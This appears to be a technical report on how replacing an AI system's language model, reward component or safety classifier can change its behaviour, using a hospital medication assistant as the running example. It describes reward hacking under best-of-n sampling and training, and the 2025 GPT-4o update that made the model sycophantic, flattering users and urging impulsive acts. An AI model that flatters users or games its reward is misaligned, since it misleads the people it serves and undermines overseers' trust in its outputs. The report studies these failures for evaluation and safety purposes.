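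Suppliers also sell one model under two names. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as one model with different safeguards. Evidence about the model's underlying capabilities may well carry over from one product to the other, but evidence about what the system refuses to do would not, because refusals depend on the safeguards.

Label and behaviour can therefore agree or disagree in four ways.

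| Label | Behaviour | Example | Result if only a new label starts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A second copy of a model, with the same runtime, prompt, settings and kind of input | No review, and probably no need for one |
| Same | Different | The GM switch; MCAS after March 2016; a redirected alias | No review, although the old evidence may no longer apply |
| Different | Same | An unchanged model that the supplier has renamed | A short review that finds nothing |
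| Different | Different | A new model sold under a new version number | A review, as there should be |

Needlessly reviewing a renamed model might take an afternoon, because comparing the files would answer most of the questions. A part that is changed but keeps its old name can stay in service for years, as the GM switch did. Missing a change is usually much worse than doing a needless review, so a supplier should err on the side of changing the label too often.

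### When one component can safely replace another

Programmers also have to decide whether one piece of software can replace another. *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (Liskov and Wing, 1994) gives an exact test for this. It starts with the example of a stack, a collection that returns the item added last, and a queue, which returns the item added first. Both might have operations called "put" and "get". An automatic check of names and data types would accept either one in place of the other, but a program written for a stack will probably fail if it gets a queue.

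They also give an example in which the names differ but the replacement is safe. A bag is a collection whose "get" operation may return any item in it. A stack's operations are called "push" and "pop", but a stack can replace a bag because "pop" returns the last item added, which is an item that a bag may return. A bag cannot replace a stack, because it might return a different item. Safe replacement is therefore a one-way relationship, whereas "equivalent" suggests that the swap works in both directions.

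In general, Liskov and Wing require that any property a user can prove about the old type of component from its specification must also be true of the new type. For each operation, this gives two main rules about its pre-condition (what must be true before someone uses it) and its post-condition (what it promises afterwards):

old pre-condition ⇒ new pre-condition

new post-condition ⇒ old post-condition

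The arrow means "implies". The replacement must not require anything of its users that the original did not, and it must guarantee at least as much. For example, a 32-bit integer cannot replace a 64-bit one, because some operations that used to succeed on large numbers would now fail. The replacement also must not produce new kinds of error, and any property that the old specification guaranteed would always hold must still hold.

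Suppose the hospital specifies its language model as follows. The model must accept any record that contains the patient's age, weight and kidney function and is no longer than 8,000 words. It must answer within five seconds, and the answer must begin with "give", "change" or "ask a pharmacist". The supplier offers three possible replacements:

- Model A accepts records of up to 16,000 words and answers within three seconds, in the same format. It passes, because every record that was short enough before is still short enough, and every answer within three seconds is also within five.
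- Model B also needs the patient's height. It demands more than the old model and fails, even if its advice is more accurate.
- Model C sometimes begins with "monitor". It promises less about the format and fails, because the hospital's software has no rule for that word. The advice itself might be better medicine.

Models B and C could still be worth having, but the hospital would have to change other things first. If the hospital installs model A and begins sending it records of 12,000 words, it cannot go back to the old model without shortening the records again.

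These rules work best when someone can prove what a component does, and nobody can do that for a large language model. The supplier could at best promise an error rate. If the old model missed at most one listed allergy in 1,000 relevant orders and the new one misses at most one in 2,000, the new promise implies the old one. But the new model's misses may all involve one drug that the old model handled well, and pharmacists who learned where to double-check the old model would not know to double-check orders for that drug.

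Liskov and Wing also limit their test to properties of the form "nothing bad happens". A model that responded to every order with "ask a pharmacist" would never recommend a drug to an allergic patient, but it would be useless. The hospital therefore has to specify how often the model must give a usable answer as well as which errors it must avoid.

### Hyrum's law

The test covers only the properties in the specification, but users also rely on properties outside it. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed what programmers call Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, each of its observable behaviours will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises.

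Suppose the old language model always put the dose first, as in "Give 500 mg", although the specification didn't require it. A hospital programmer noticed this and wrote a tool that copies the first number in the advice into the pharmacy's order form. The supplier then replaces the model with one that writes "Give this 70 kg patient 500 mg". The new advice is medically identical and satisfies the specification, but the tool now enters the dose as 70 instead of 500.

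GM's engineers made a related mistake. They judged the switch by how a slipped key affected the engine and steering, and overlooked the airbags, which also relied on the key staying in "run". Their mistake shows that listing a part's uses can be as important as listing its properties.

The hospital can find many of the dependencies that matter, although Hyrum's law, taken literally, would rule out every change because somebody might depend even on a bug. It can search for software that reads the model's advice, ask pharmacists which parts of the advice they look at, and compare the old and new models on past orders, including differences that the specification allows. It can then add each dependency to the specification or remove it, for example by having the model put the dose in a separate field. The search will probably miss some dependencies, because free text has far more observable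 features than a valve or a number.

### What labels are still good for

A specification by behaviour cannot distinguish between two components that both satisfy it. If a fault later appears in a property that nobody specified, the hospital needs labels to find out which advice came from the faulty version. Traceability therefore requires the hospital to store the exact version of the model, classifier, prompt and settings with every piece of advice. An alias such as "latest" is not enough, because it may have referred to three different models over the year.

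Labels also make a recall possible. GM's recall eventually covered 2.6 million vehicles, and Auto Service World attributes its size to the difficulty of telling good switches from bad ones. An AI supplier that finds a fault in a reward component can identify the affected models only if it recorded which version it used to train each one.

Rolling back to an earlier version after a new one causes trouble requires a precise label for the old version, a supplier that still offers it, and a system that still works with it. If the hospital has changed its classifier's blocking threshold or lengthened its patient records since the update, restoring the old model alone will create a combination that nobody has tested. The hospital should therefore store the labels of all the parts as a set, and practise restoring that set before it needs to.

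## Replacing the model

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's medication assistant offers a new language model that gives correct advice on 95% of test orders, the same as the old one. The hospital could reasonably conclude that the two models are about equally good, but not that they give the same advice, because the score measures only how many mistakes a model makes, not which orders they affect. Two models could each get 500 of 10,000 orders wrong with none of those orders in common.

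### Models that are equal only on the test

Engineers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) shows that one training process can often produce many different models that do equally well on such a test. The paper calls such a process underspecified. It returns one of the possible models more or less by chance, and engineers cannot tell which one from the test score.

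Researchers trained 50 image-recognition networks on the same pictures by the same procedure, varying only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test pictures, the networks' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was little or no guide to its accuracy on damaged ones.

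The same thing happened with a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions that differed only in some random starting values. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 photographs came from that type of camera, but the small sample does not easily explain the extra variation.

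If a fault comes from misleading training data, as it did in the image system that relied on snow in the background, a retrained model will probably have the same fault, and the users' existing precautions will still work. With an underspecified process, however, the fault can differ from one model to the next. A hospital that has learned over a year where its model is weak can't assume that a retrained model has the same weaknesses, even if the supplier changed only the random seed.

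### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, proposed measuring an update by its negative flip rate (NFR), the share of all test cases that are negative flips:

NFR = (cases where the old model is right and the new one is wrong) ÷ (all cases)

The two models' scores set limits on this rate. If the old model's accuracy is *a* and the new model's is *b*, then:

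max(0, *a* − *b*) ≤ NFR ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *b*)

Negative flips are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Their share of all cases must be at least as large as any drop in accuracy, so if accuracy falls from 95% to 93%, at least 2% of cases are negative flips. Their share can't exceed the share of cases the old model got right or the share the new model gets wrong.

At the hospital, the old and new models are both 95% accurate, so the new model could get anywhere from 0 to 5% of orders wrong that the old one got right. With 10,000 orders a day, that is up to 500 new mistakes, offset by the same number of corrected ones. A new model with 97% accuracy would make 200 fewer mistakes a day overall, but its 300 mistakes could all be on orders the old model got right.

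Real models usually fall between these limits. Yan and colleagues trained the same image network twice from different starting weights. Both versions scored 78.3% but differed on 10.4% of the pictures, which implies a negative flip rate of 5.2%. In another pair of networks with the same design, negative flips were about 30% as common as they would have been if the two networks' mistakes were unrelated. If the hospital's two models behaved like that second pair, about 145 orders a day would be newly wrong.

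Suppliers can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the cases that the old one got right. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. The hospital could ask for an update with few negative flips as well as a good score. It would still have to look at the individual flips, because the rate counts all flips equally, and a wrong dose of a blood thinner matters more than a wrong dose of a vitamin.

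### New versions of a language model

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also use negative flips to assess new versions of language models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested the effect of installing a newer version and changing nothing else. They had 23 versions from six model families grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors on two public test sets, from 2019 and 2020. The table gives results for a prompt that simply asks for a grade.

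| Update | Accuracy, 2019 set | Accuracy, 2020 set | Negative flips, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) to Qwen 3 (8B) | 58.1% to 42.8% | 59.5% to 48.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 23.8% to 40.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 58.8% to 62.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 44.2% to 53.3% | 4.8% |
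| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but the figures only make sense as shares of all cases. GPT-4o Mini got about 58% of the grades right, and 28% of those would be only 16% of all cases. Accuracy fell by about 21 points, so at least 21% of all cases must be negative flips. If 28% of all cases were negative flips, GPT-5 Mini wrongly graded nearly half of the cases that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

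The Llama and Flash Lite updates are more relevant to a reviewer than one that lowers accuracy by 20 points, which nobody would call equivalent. Both made the model clearly better on average but still produced negative flips in about 6% of cases. Going back from Llama 3.1 to the older Llama 3 would be worse, losing the correct grade in 21.8% of cases, so a hospital that rolls back an update should also expect new mistakes.

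The small update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused the least disruption, and some of its 2.3% may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times and found that average accuracy barely changed, but they don't report how often individual grades changed between runs. Grading search results is also very different from checking drug doses, and even the human grades are partly a matter of judgement. The hospital shouldn't assume these rates apply to its own system, but it has good reason to expect some negative flips even from a better model.

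### Compressed copies and different servers

A supplier can also replace a model with a compressed copy, for example through quantization, which lowers the precision of the model's weights. Engineers often treat the copy as equivalent because its scores hardly change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared compressed language models with their originals answer by answer. Accuracy usually changed by 2% or less, but 5% or more of the answers could change, and up to 13.6% did under some compression schemes.

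Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public test records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The median change in score was 2.2 percentage points, while the median share of answers that changed between right and wrong was 12%. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh notes that such a tie is more likely to occur by chance on a small test.

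Newer compression methods seem to change fewer answers. Among the more recent models in Singh's collection, which all came from one vendor, the median share of changed answers was 4.8%. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing a model that answers questions about pictures changed 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%). But compression may also affect behaviour that accuracy tests don't cover. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which quantization destroyed a model's safety training but left its accuracy effectively unchanged. The hospital should therefore check separately that a compressed model still refuses the requests it should refuse.

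Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a predefined limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Readers therefore have no standard to check the claims against, although Singh doesn't call any of them false and several may well be right.

Even with the same weights, a model can behave differently on another company's servers. Hosts choose the randomness settings, default instructions and underlying software, and according to *API-TAIL* (2026) they usually don't document these choices. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether a customer could distinguish two services hosting the same model by their text alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 1.00 for one model, 0.85 for another and 0.67 for a third. The paired services ran the model at different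 numerical precisions and belonged to different companies, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. The results give the hospital a reason to treat a change of host as a change to the model, although they don't show that either service gave worse answers.

### Prompts and software written for the old model

By the time a hospital replaces its model, people have adjusted many other things to suit the old one, most obviously the prompt. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second prompt, which has the model rate how well a passage answers a list of questions and then works out the grade from those ratings. With this prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first test set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second, although the same switch had ruined the system that used the first prompt. A supplier's test results may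 therefore be a poor guide to how a new model will perform with the hospital's prompt.

Software that reads the model's answers can also cause problems. In a small test, Singh scored the same set of answers to maths problems with two different rules for finding the final answer in the text. Measured accuracy was 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. If a new model words its advice differently, the hospital's software could misread good advice on a similar scale.

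*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for language-model systems that propose responses to equipment failures in process plants. Vyas and colleagues expect an update to break the output format more often than it damages the reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results don't support this. They had a Gemini model sort the Gemini Flash family's negative flips by cause and checked a sample of 50 by hand. Bad formatting accounted for only 4.6% of the flips with the simple prompt and none with the other prompt. Vyas and colleagues point out that software can easily detect formatting faults, but a correctly formatted answer with the wrong dose is much harder to catch.

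### History left by the old model

Some AI systems keep a record of their earlier work and read it before starting the next task. A replacement model therefore starts with a history that another model wrote. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that shopped online, planned trips and searched the web over a series of linked sessions. Partway through each series, the researchers switched models and gave the new one the old one's full record, including its reasoning. They compared the results with runs in which the new model had done all the sessions itself.

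To measure how far the new model's habits moved, they used this formula:

shift = (*v*<sub>inherited</sub> − *v*<sub>own</sub>) ÷ (*v*<sub>old</sub> − *v*<sub>own</sub>)

Here *v* is the average value of a habit, such as the number of words in a product search. Suppose the new model averages 4 words per search with its own history, the old model averages 10, and the new model averages 7 after inheriting the old one's history. The shift is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5, or halfway to the old model's habit. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the new model matches the old one.

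On shopping tasks, the large model Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the small model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the small model. It also completed fewer of the remaining tasks than it did with its own history, averaging 23.7% with the small model's full history and 29.9% with summaries of it. The small model did better when it inherited the large model's full history, but it lost most of that benefit when it received summaries instead.

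The old model's mistakes do not fully explain the effect, because it persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. They do not claim that the borrowed habits caused the change in performance. They also tested only models whose reasoning they could read, which excluded the main commercial ones. A history that contains a model's advice but not its reasoning might have a weaker influence.

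Inheriting a history did harm when a stronger model replaced a weaker one, which is the usual kind of update. If the medication assistant's earlier advice is stored in the patient's record, the new model will read it. Tests on new patients would miss any effect of this, so the hospital should also test the new model on some records that contain the old model's advice.

### People who knew the old model

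Pharmacists also learn from experience when to trust the assistant. Suppose the old model makes 500 mistakes a day, mostly on patients with poor kidney function. The pharmacists know this, check those orders carefully and catch 400 of the mistakes, so 100 reach patients. The new model makes only 300 mistakes a day, but they involve drug interactions, where the pharmacists have learned to trust the assistant. If they catch 100 of these, 200 reach patients. Patients are then worse off with the more accurate model, at least until the pharmacists learn its weaknesses.

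The hospital can shorten this period by showing the pharmacists examples of negative flips before the new model goes live. A list of the order types on which the new model does worse would probably help them more than its average score.

Users have complained about losing models they knew. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-5.6 from its ChatGPT app in December 2026, one user called it the only model usable for cybersecurity research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). Others said they could not recreate the rhythm of its conversation by moving their documents and settings to a new model, as ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* reports. These complaints come from people who cared enough to post them, so they don't show how common such losses are. They do suggest that a model with better test results can still be worse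 for a particular person's work.

### Replacements the operator did not choose

So far the hospital has been able to decide whether to accept a new model, but it may have no choice if the model runs on the supplier's servers. A moving alias can start pointing to a new model at any time, and Vyas and colleagues warn that cloud models may change without notice even when the provider gives them version numbers. They advise plants to replay past equipment faults whenever the model changes. An operator can do this only if it knows the model has changed, so it might also run a few fixed test cases every day to detect changes.

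Suppliers usually announce when they will retire a model, but the notice can be short and the terms can depend on how a customer accesses the model. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*, this applied to people who used the model through a subscription. Developers whose software used it through OpenAI's programming interface (API) could keep it. Two hospitals using GPT-5.5 for the same job could therefore have faced different deadlines, and neither could have worked out which one applied from a record that gave only the model's name.

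OpenAI seems to have kept to its plan. In November it said that it would retire GPT-5.6 from the same products on 23 December and would generally continue to retire models two generations back, which frees computing power for newer ones. The API was still exempt on 1 December, when GPT-5.5 had no shutdown date there, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

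Subscribers got about a month's notice for GPT-5.6, whereas API customers had six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would shut down on 11 December. After that date, any program that still requests either model should get an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) stop working on the same day. Switching can also require changing more than the model's name, because some replacements reject settings that the old models accepted.

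TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026 Google would automatically send requests for two of its older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to newer models. A customer's program would keep working, but the answers could change.

Automatic rerouting is convenient for most customers, but an error is usually safer for a hospital. If the medication assistant stops, staff notice at once and can send orders to a pharmacist, although 10,000 orders a day would quickly overwhelm the pharmacy unless it had planned for this. If another model answers instead, the hospital relies on advice from a model it has never tested, possibly without anyone there knowing. The best protection against both problems is to start testing a successor well before the retirement date.

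The hospital could avoid forced retirements by running an openly available model on its own computers, where the model changes only when the hospital changes it. But its computers may be too small for the full model, so it might have to use a compressed copy. The hospital would then have to test that copy separately, even if it had already tested the original.

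## Replacing a reward component

When a supplier replaces the medication assistant's language model, the hospital can test the new model directly, whereas a new reward component reaches the hospital only through the next retrained model. The new component may well have scored as highly as the old one on a fair test, but that score can be a poor guide to the model it will produce, because training rewards the highest-scoring answers, including any that the component scores highly by mistake.

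### How training enlarges a scoring error

A common kind of reward component is a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. It then scores the answers that the language model writes during its own training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the result that this training aims at:

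new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × score) ÷ *Z*

Here β determines how strongly the training favours high scores, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the medication assistant gives a piece of bad advice in 0.1% of answers, and a new reward model mistakenly scores that advice 5 and everything else 0. The bad advice rises to about 13% of answers with β = 1, and to about 96% with β = 2. Real training only approximates the formula, and developers often stop it early, but it still tends to make high-scoring answers more common.

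The same thing can happen without any training. In best-of-*n* sampling, a program draws *n* answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a new reward model ranks 1,000 possible answers to a prompt correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It is wrong only on the 999 pairs that include the worst answer, out of 499,500, so it orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. But a program that scores all 1,000 answers and keeps the top one will always return the worst.

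If the program draws fewer answers, it is less likely to draw the bad one. The table is based on the assumption that the program draws different answers at random and that quality rises in equal steps from 0 for the worst answer to 100 for the best.

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the worst | Average quality | Average quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
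| 10 | 1% | 90 | 91 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 94 | 97 |
| 100 | 10% | 89 | 99 |
| 500 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 100 |

Average answer quality peaks at about 31 draws and then falls, although the average score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward hacking. Someone who tested the reward model with 10 draws would find it almost as good as a perfect one.

The number of ranking errors a reward model makes matters less than where they occur. A reward model might rank 1,000 answers correctly except that it puts the best one last. It gets 999 pairs wrong, but a program that picks its top-ranked answer still gets the second-best answer every time.

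Quality can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: it can keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the outcome depends on the highest scores that correct and incorrect answers receive. A reward model can therefore score correct answers higher on average and still fail if the few highest scores go to wrong ones. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots. The more candidate actions the system scored, the more it favoured those with over-optimistic scores, and choosing at random among several high-scoring candidates helped only modestly.

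Best-of-*n* sampling can return only answers that the language model already produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a rare bad answer this way depends on how often the model produces one and how many answers are sampled. Training can go further, because each reward for a bad answer makes the model more likely to produce it again.

### Reward models with the same test score

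*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment by Google researchers, showed that reward models can perform similarly on test data and then behave differently in use. The researchers built 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds, with five for the initial training on general text and five for the later training on the task. The largest reward models for judging summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

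Two reward models with different initial seeds, each used to pick the best of 16 answers, picked different answers more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Reward models with other initial seeds also scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that chose them did, which suggests that each model was partly selecting for its own errors. Without that gap in scores, the disagreement could have been harmless, because several of the 16 answers might have been about equally good. The reward models disagreed even more during training.

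Training also produced habits that the human preferences did not explain. In the assistant's preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of five reward models. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write summaries consistent with the source text, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Leaving out numbers avoids getting them wrong, but a medication assistant with the same habit might omit the dose.

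The chosen summaries beat those of the original model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, and 90% of the time with an average of five that had different initial seeds. The list habit persisted, however, because all five shared the error behind it. A supplier that checks a new reward model only against similar ones could miss such an error.

Accuracy on pairs also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers that a language model is likely to write. They measured the spread of scores by taking two such answers at random:

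reward variance = ½ × average of (first score − second score)²

A reward model might give gibberish a very low score and score all sensible answers almost the same as each other. It could still rank every answer correctly, but a language model that rarely writes gibberish would learn very little from it.

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to the likely answers. It improved a small language model more slowly than less accurate reward models did. The team measured improvement with another reward model instead of human judges, so the result depends partly on that model. Accuracy still matters, because long training with an inaccurate reward model can make the answers worse. In best-of-*n* sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

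In a comparison of five ordinary reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on a standard set of answers, 76.2%, was right on only 58.7% of pairs of answers written by the language model it was going to train. Reward models with this gap trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. The best reward model also varied between language models, so a replacement that is equivalent for the current language model may not be equivalent for the next one.

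### What benchmark scores predict

Suppliers often choose reward models by their scores on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well the models picked the best of 16 answers.

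The benchmark score predicted training results much less well. When Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, well-matched reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of development than the language model, even if both lines started from the same base model, so some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top reward model to their own model instead of using the reward model itself.

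*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much the language model improved. Accuracy on prompts close to the training prompts predicted that improvement much better. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation among the top reward models on the first version of the benchmark. A supplier could therefore switch to a reward model with a higher benchmark score and get a worse medication assistant.

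A new reward model can also bring in values that nobody chose. Developers usually build reward models from existing language models, and Christian and colleagues found that some of the original model's leanings carry over. They describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same human preferences, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

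They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed early in training but never closed. With around 100,000 pairs or more, it largely disappeared, but reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. These results show that a supplier can change a reward component's values by changing its base model, even if it keeps all the preference data. However, the tests relied on one-word answers and mainly measured the reward models themselves, so they don't show how much of the difference would reach a trained assistant.

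### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it describes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

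A reward signal can lose influence without anyone altering it. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer scores 6 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 4 and 8. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the honest answer scores higher overall, 5.6 to 4.8. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 5.6 to 5.2. A record of reward-component versions would show no change, because only the weights changed.

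The update did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched the update because of the positive results from users.

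The user trial probably missed the same faults as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data it had just added to the training, and a model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a measure of approval. Similarly, in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models missed some of the reward hacking that an independent judge detected. A supplier should therefore test a model with data and judges that it did not use for the rewards.

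The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later post, it announced changes to its release process, under which problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned to test for sycophancy, take its expert testers' impressions more seriously, and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even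 small updates in future.

Neither post reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

OpenAI later had a less serious case but traced its cause in more detail. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage in training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this signal tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins.

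The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce a habit like this when developers reuse the model's own answers as training data. It retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

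Users and staff noticed the odd wording, which no test had caught. OpenAI found the cause by comparing its reward signals' scores for answers with and without the creatures. If the medication assistant's supplier reuses old advice as training data, a fault from a discarded reward component could carry over to models trained with the corrected one. The supplier should also record which models wrote its training data.

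### Starting the review in the training process

A list of deployed parts normally leaves out the reward component, so the supplier has to start the review from its own training process. An exception is a system that uses a reward model to choose between answers while running, because the reward model is then a deployed part. A supplier replacing a reward component is in a similar position to the maker of a biological medicine, which has to compare the product from before and after a change to its manufacturing process.

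The trigger should cover more than a new reward model, because a supplier can also change the outcome by adjusting the weights between signals, the preference data, or how strongly the training favours high scores. The hospital can't observe these changes, so its contract would need to oblige the supplier to disclose them before delivering each retrained model.

The supplier can catch some faults before training starts by scoring answers from the language model it plans to train and having experts read the highest-scoring ones. In the toy case, reading only the top answer out of 1,000 would reveal the fault, whereas only one random pair in 500 includes the bad answer. The supplier needs to repeat this check during training because the language model's answers change and may come to include kinds of text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

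### When testing the finished model is enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving the reward component out of the review. It can harm patients only through the model, so if the model passes thorough tests, it shouldn't matter how the supplier trained it. Developers also try new reward signals constantly, and most of these experiments never reach a user. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o failure gives this view some support. Most of the changes it announced concerned how it tests finished models and decides whether to launch them, and it did not announce a separate review for new reward signals.

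This argument works well for a model with a narrow task, such as choosing one of three fixed labels from a few measurements, provided the tests are independent of the rewards and nobody retrains the model afterwards. The supplier can test such a model on nearly every kind of input it will receive. The argument works less well for the medication assistant, which writes free text about all kinds of patients. Testers can't check every behavior the model might have learned, so they have to choose which ones to look for.

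Knowing what changed in the rewards helps testers choose their tests. Someone told that GPT-4o's training now rewarded users' approval could have guessed that flattery was worth testing for. A tester who knows that the medication assistant's training now rewards brevity would check for missing warnings. The supplier can provide this information with very little effort. It could let its researchers change reward signals freely in experiments and require a formal notice only when a model trained with the new signals becomes a candidate for release.

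## Replacing a safety classifier

Unlike a reward component, a safety classifier is part of the running system, so the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same advice and compare their verdicts. The comparison can still be misleading, because a verdict depends on a threshold chosen for one particular classifier, and the mistakes a classifier needs to catch depend on the model it checks.

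### Scores and thresholds

Most safety classifiers give each output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system blocks outputs that score above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that get through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the system blocks. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

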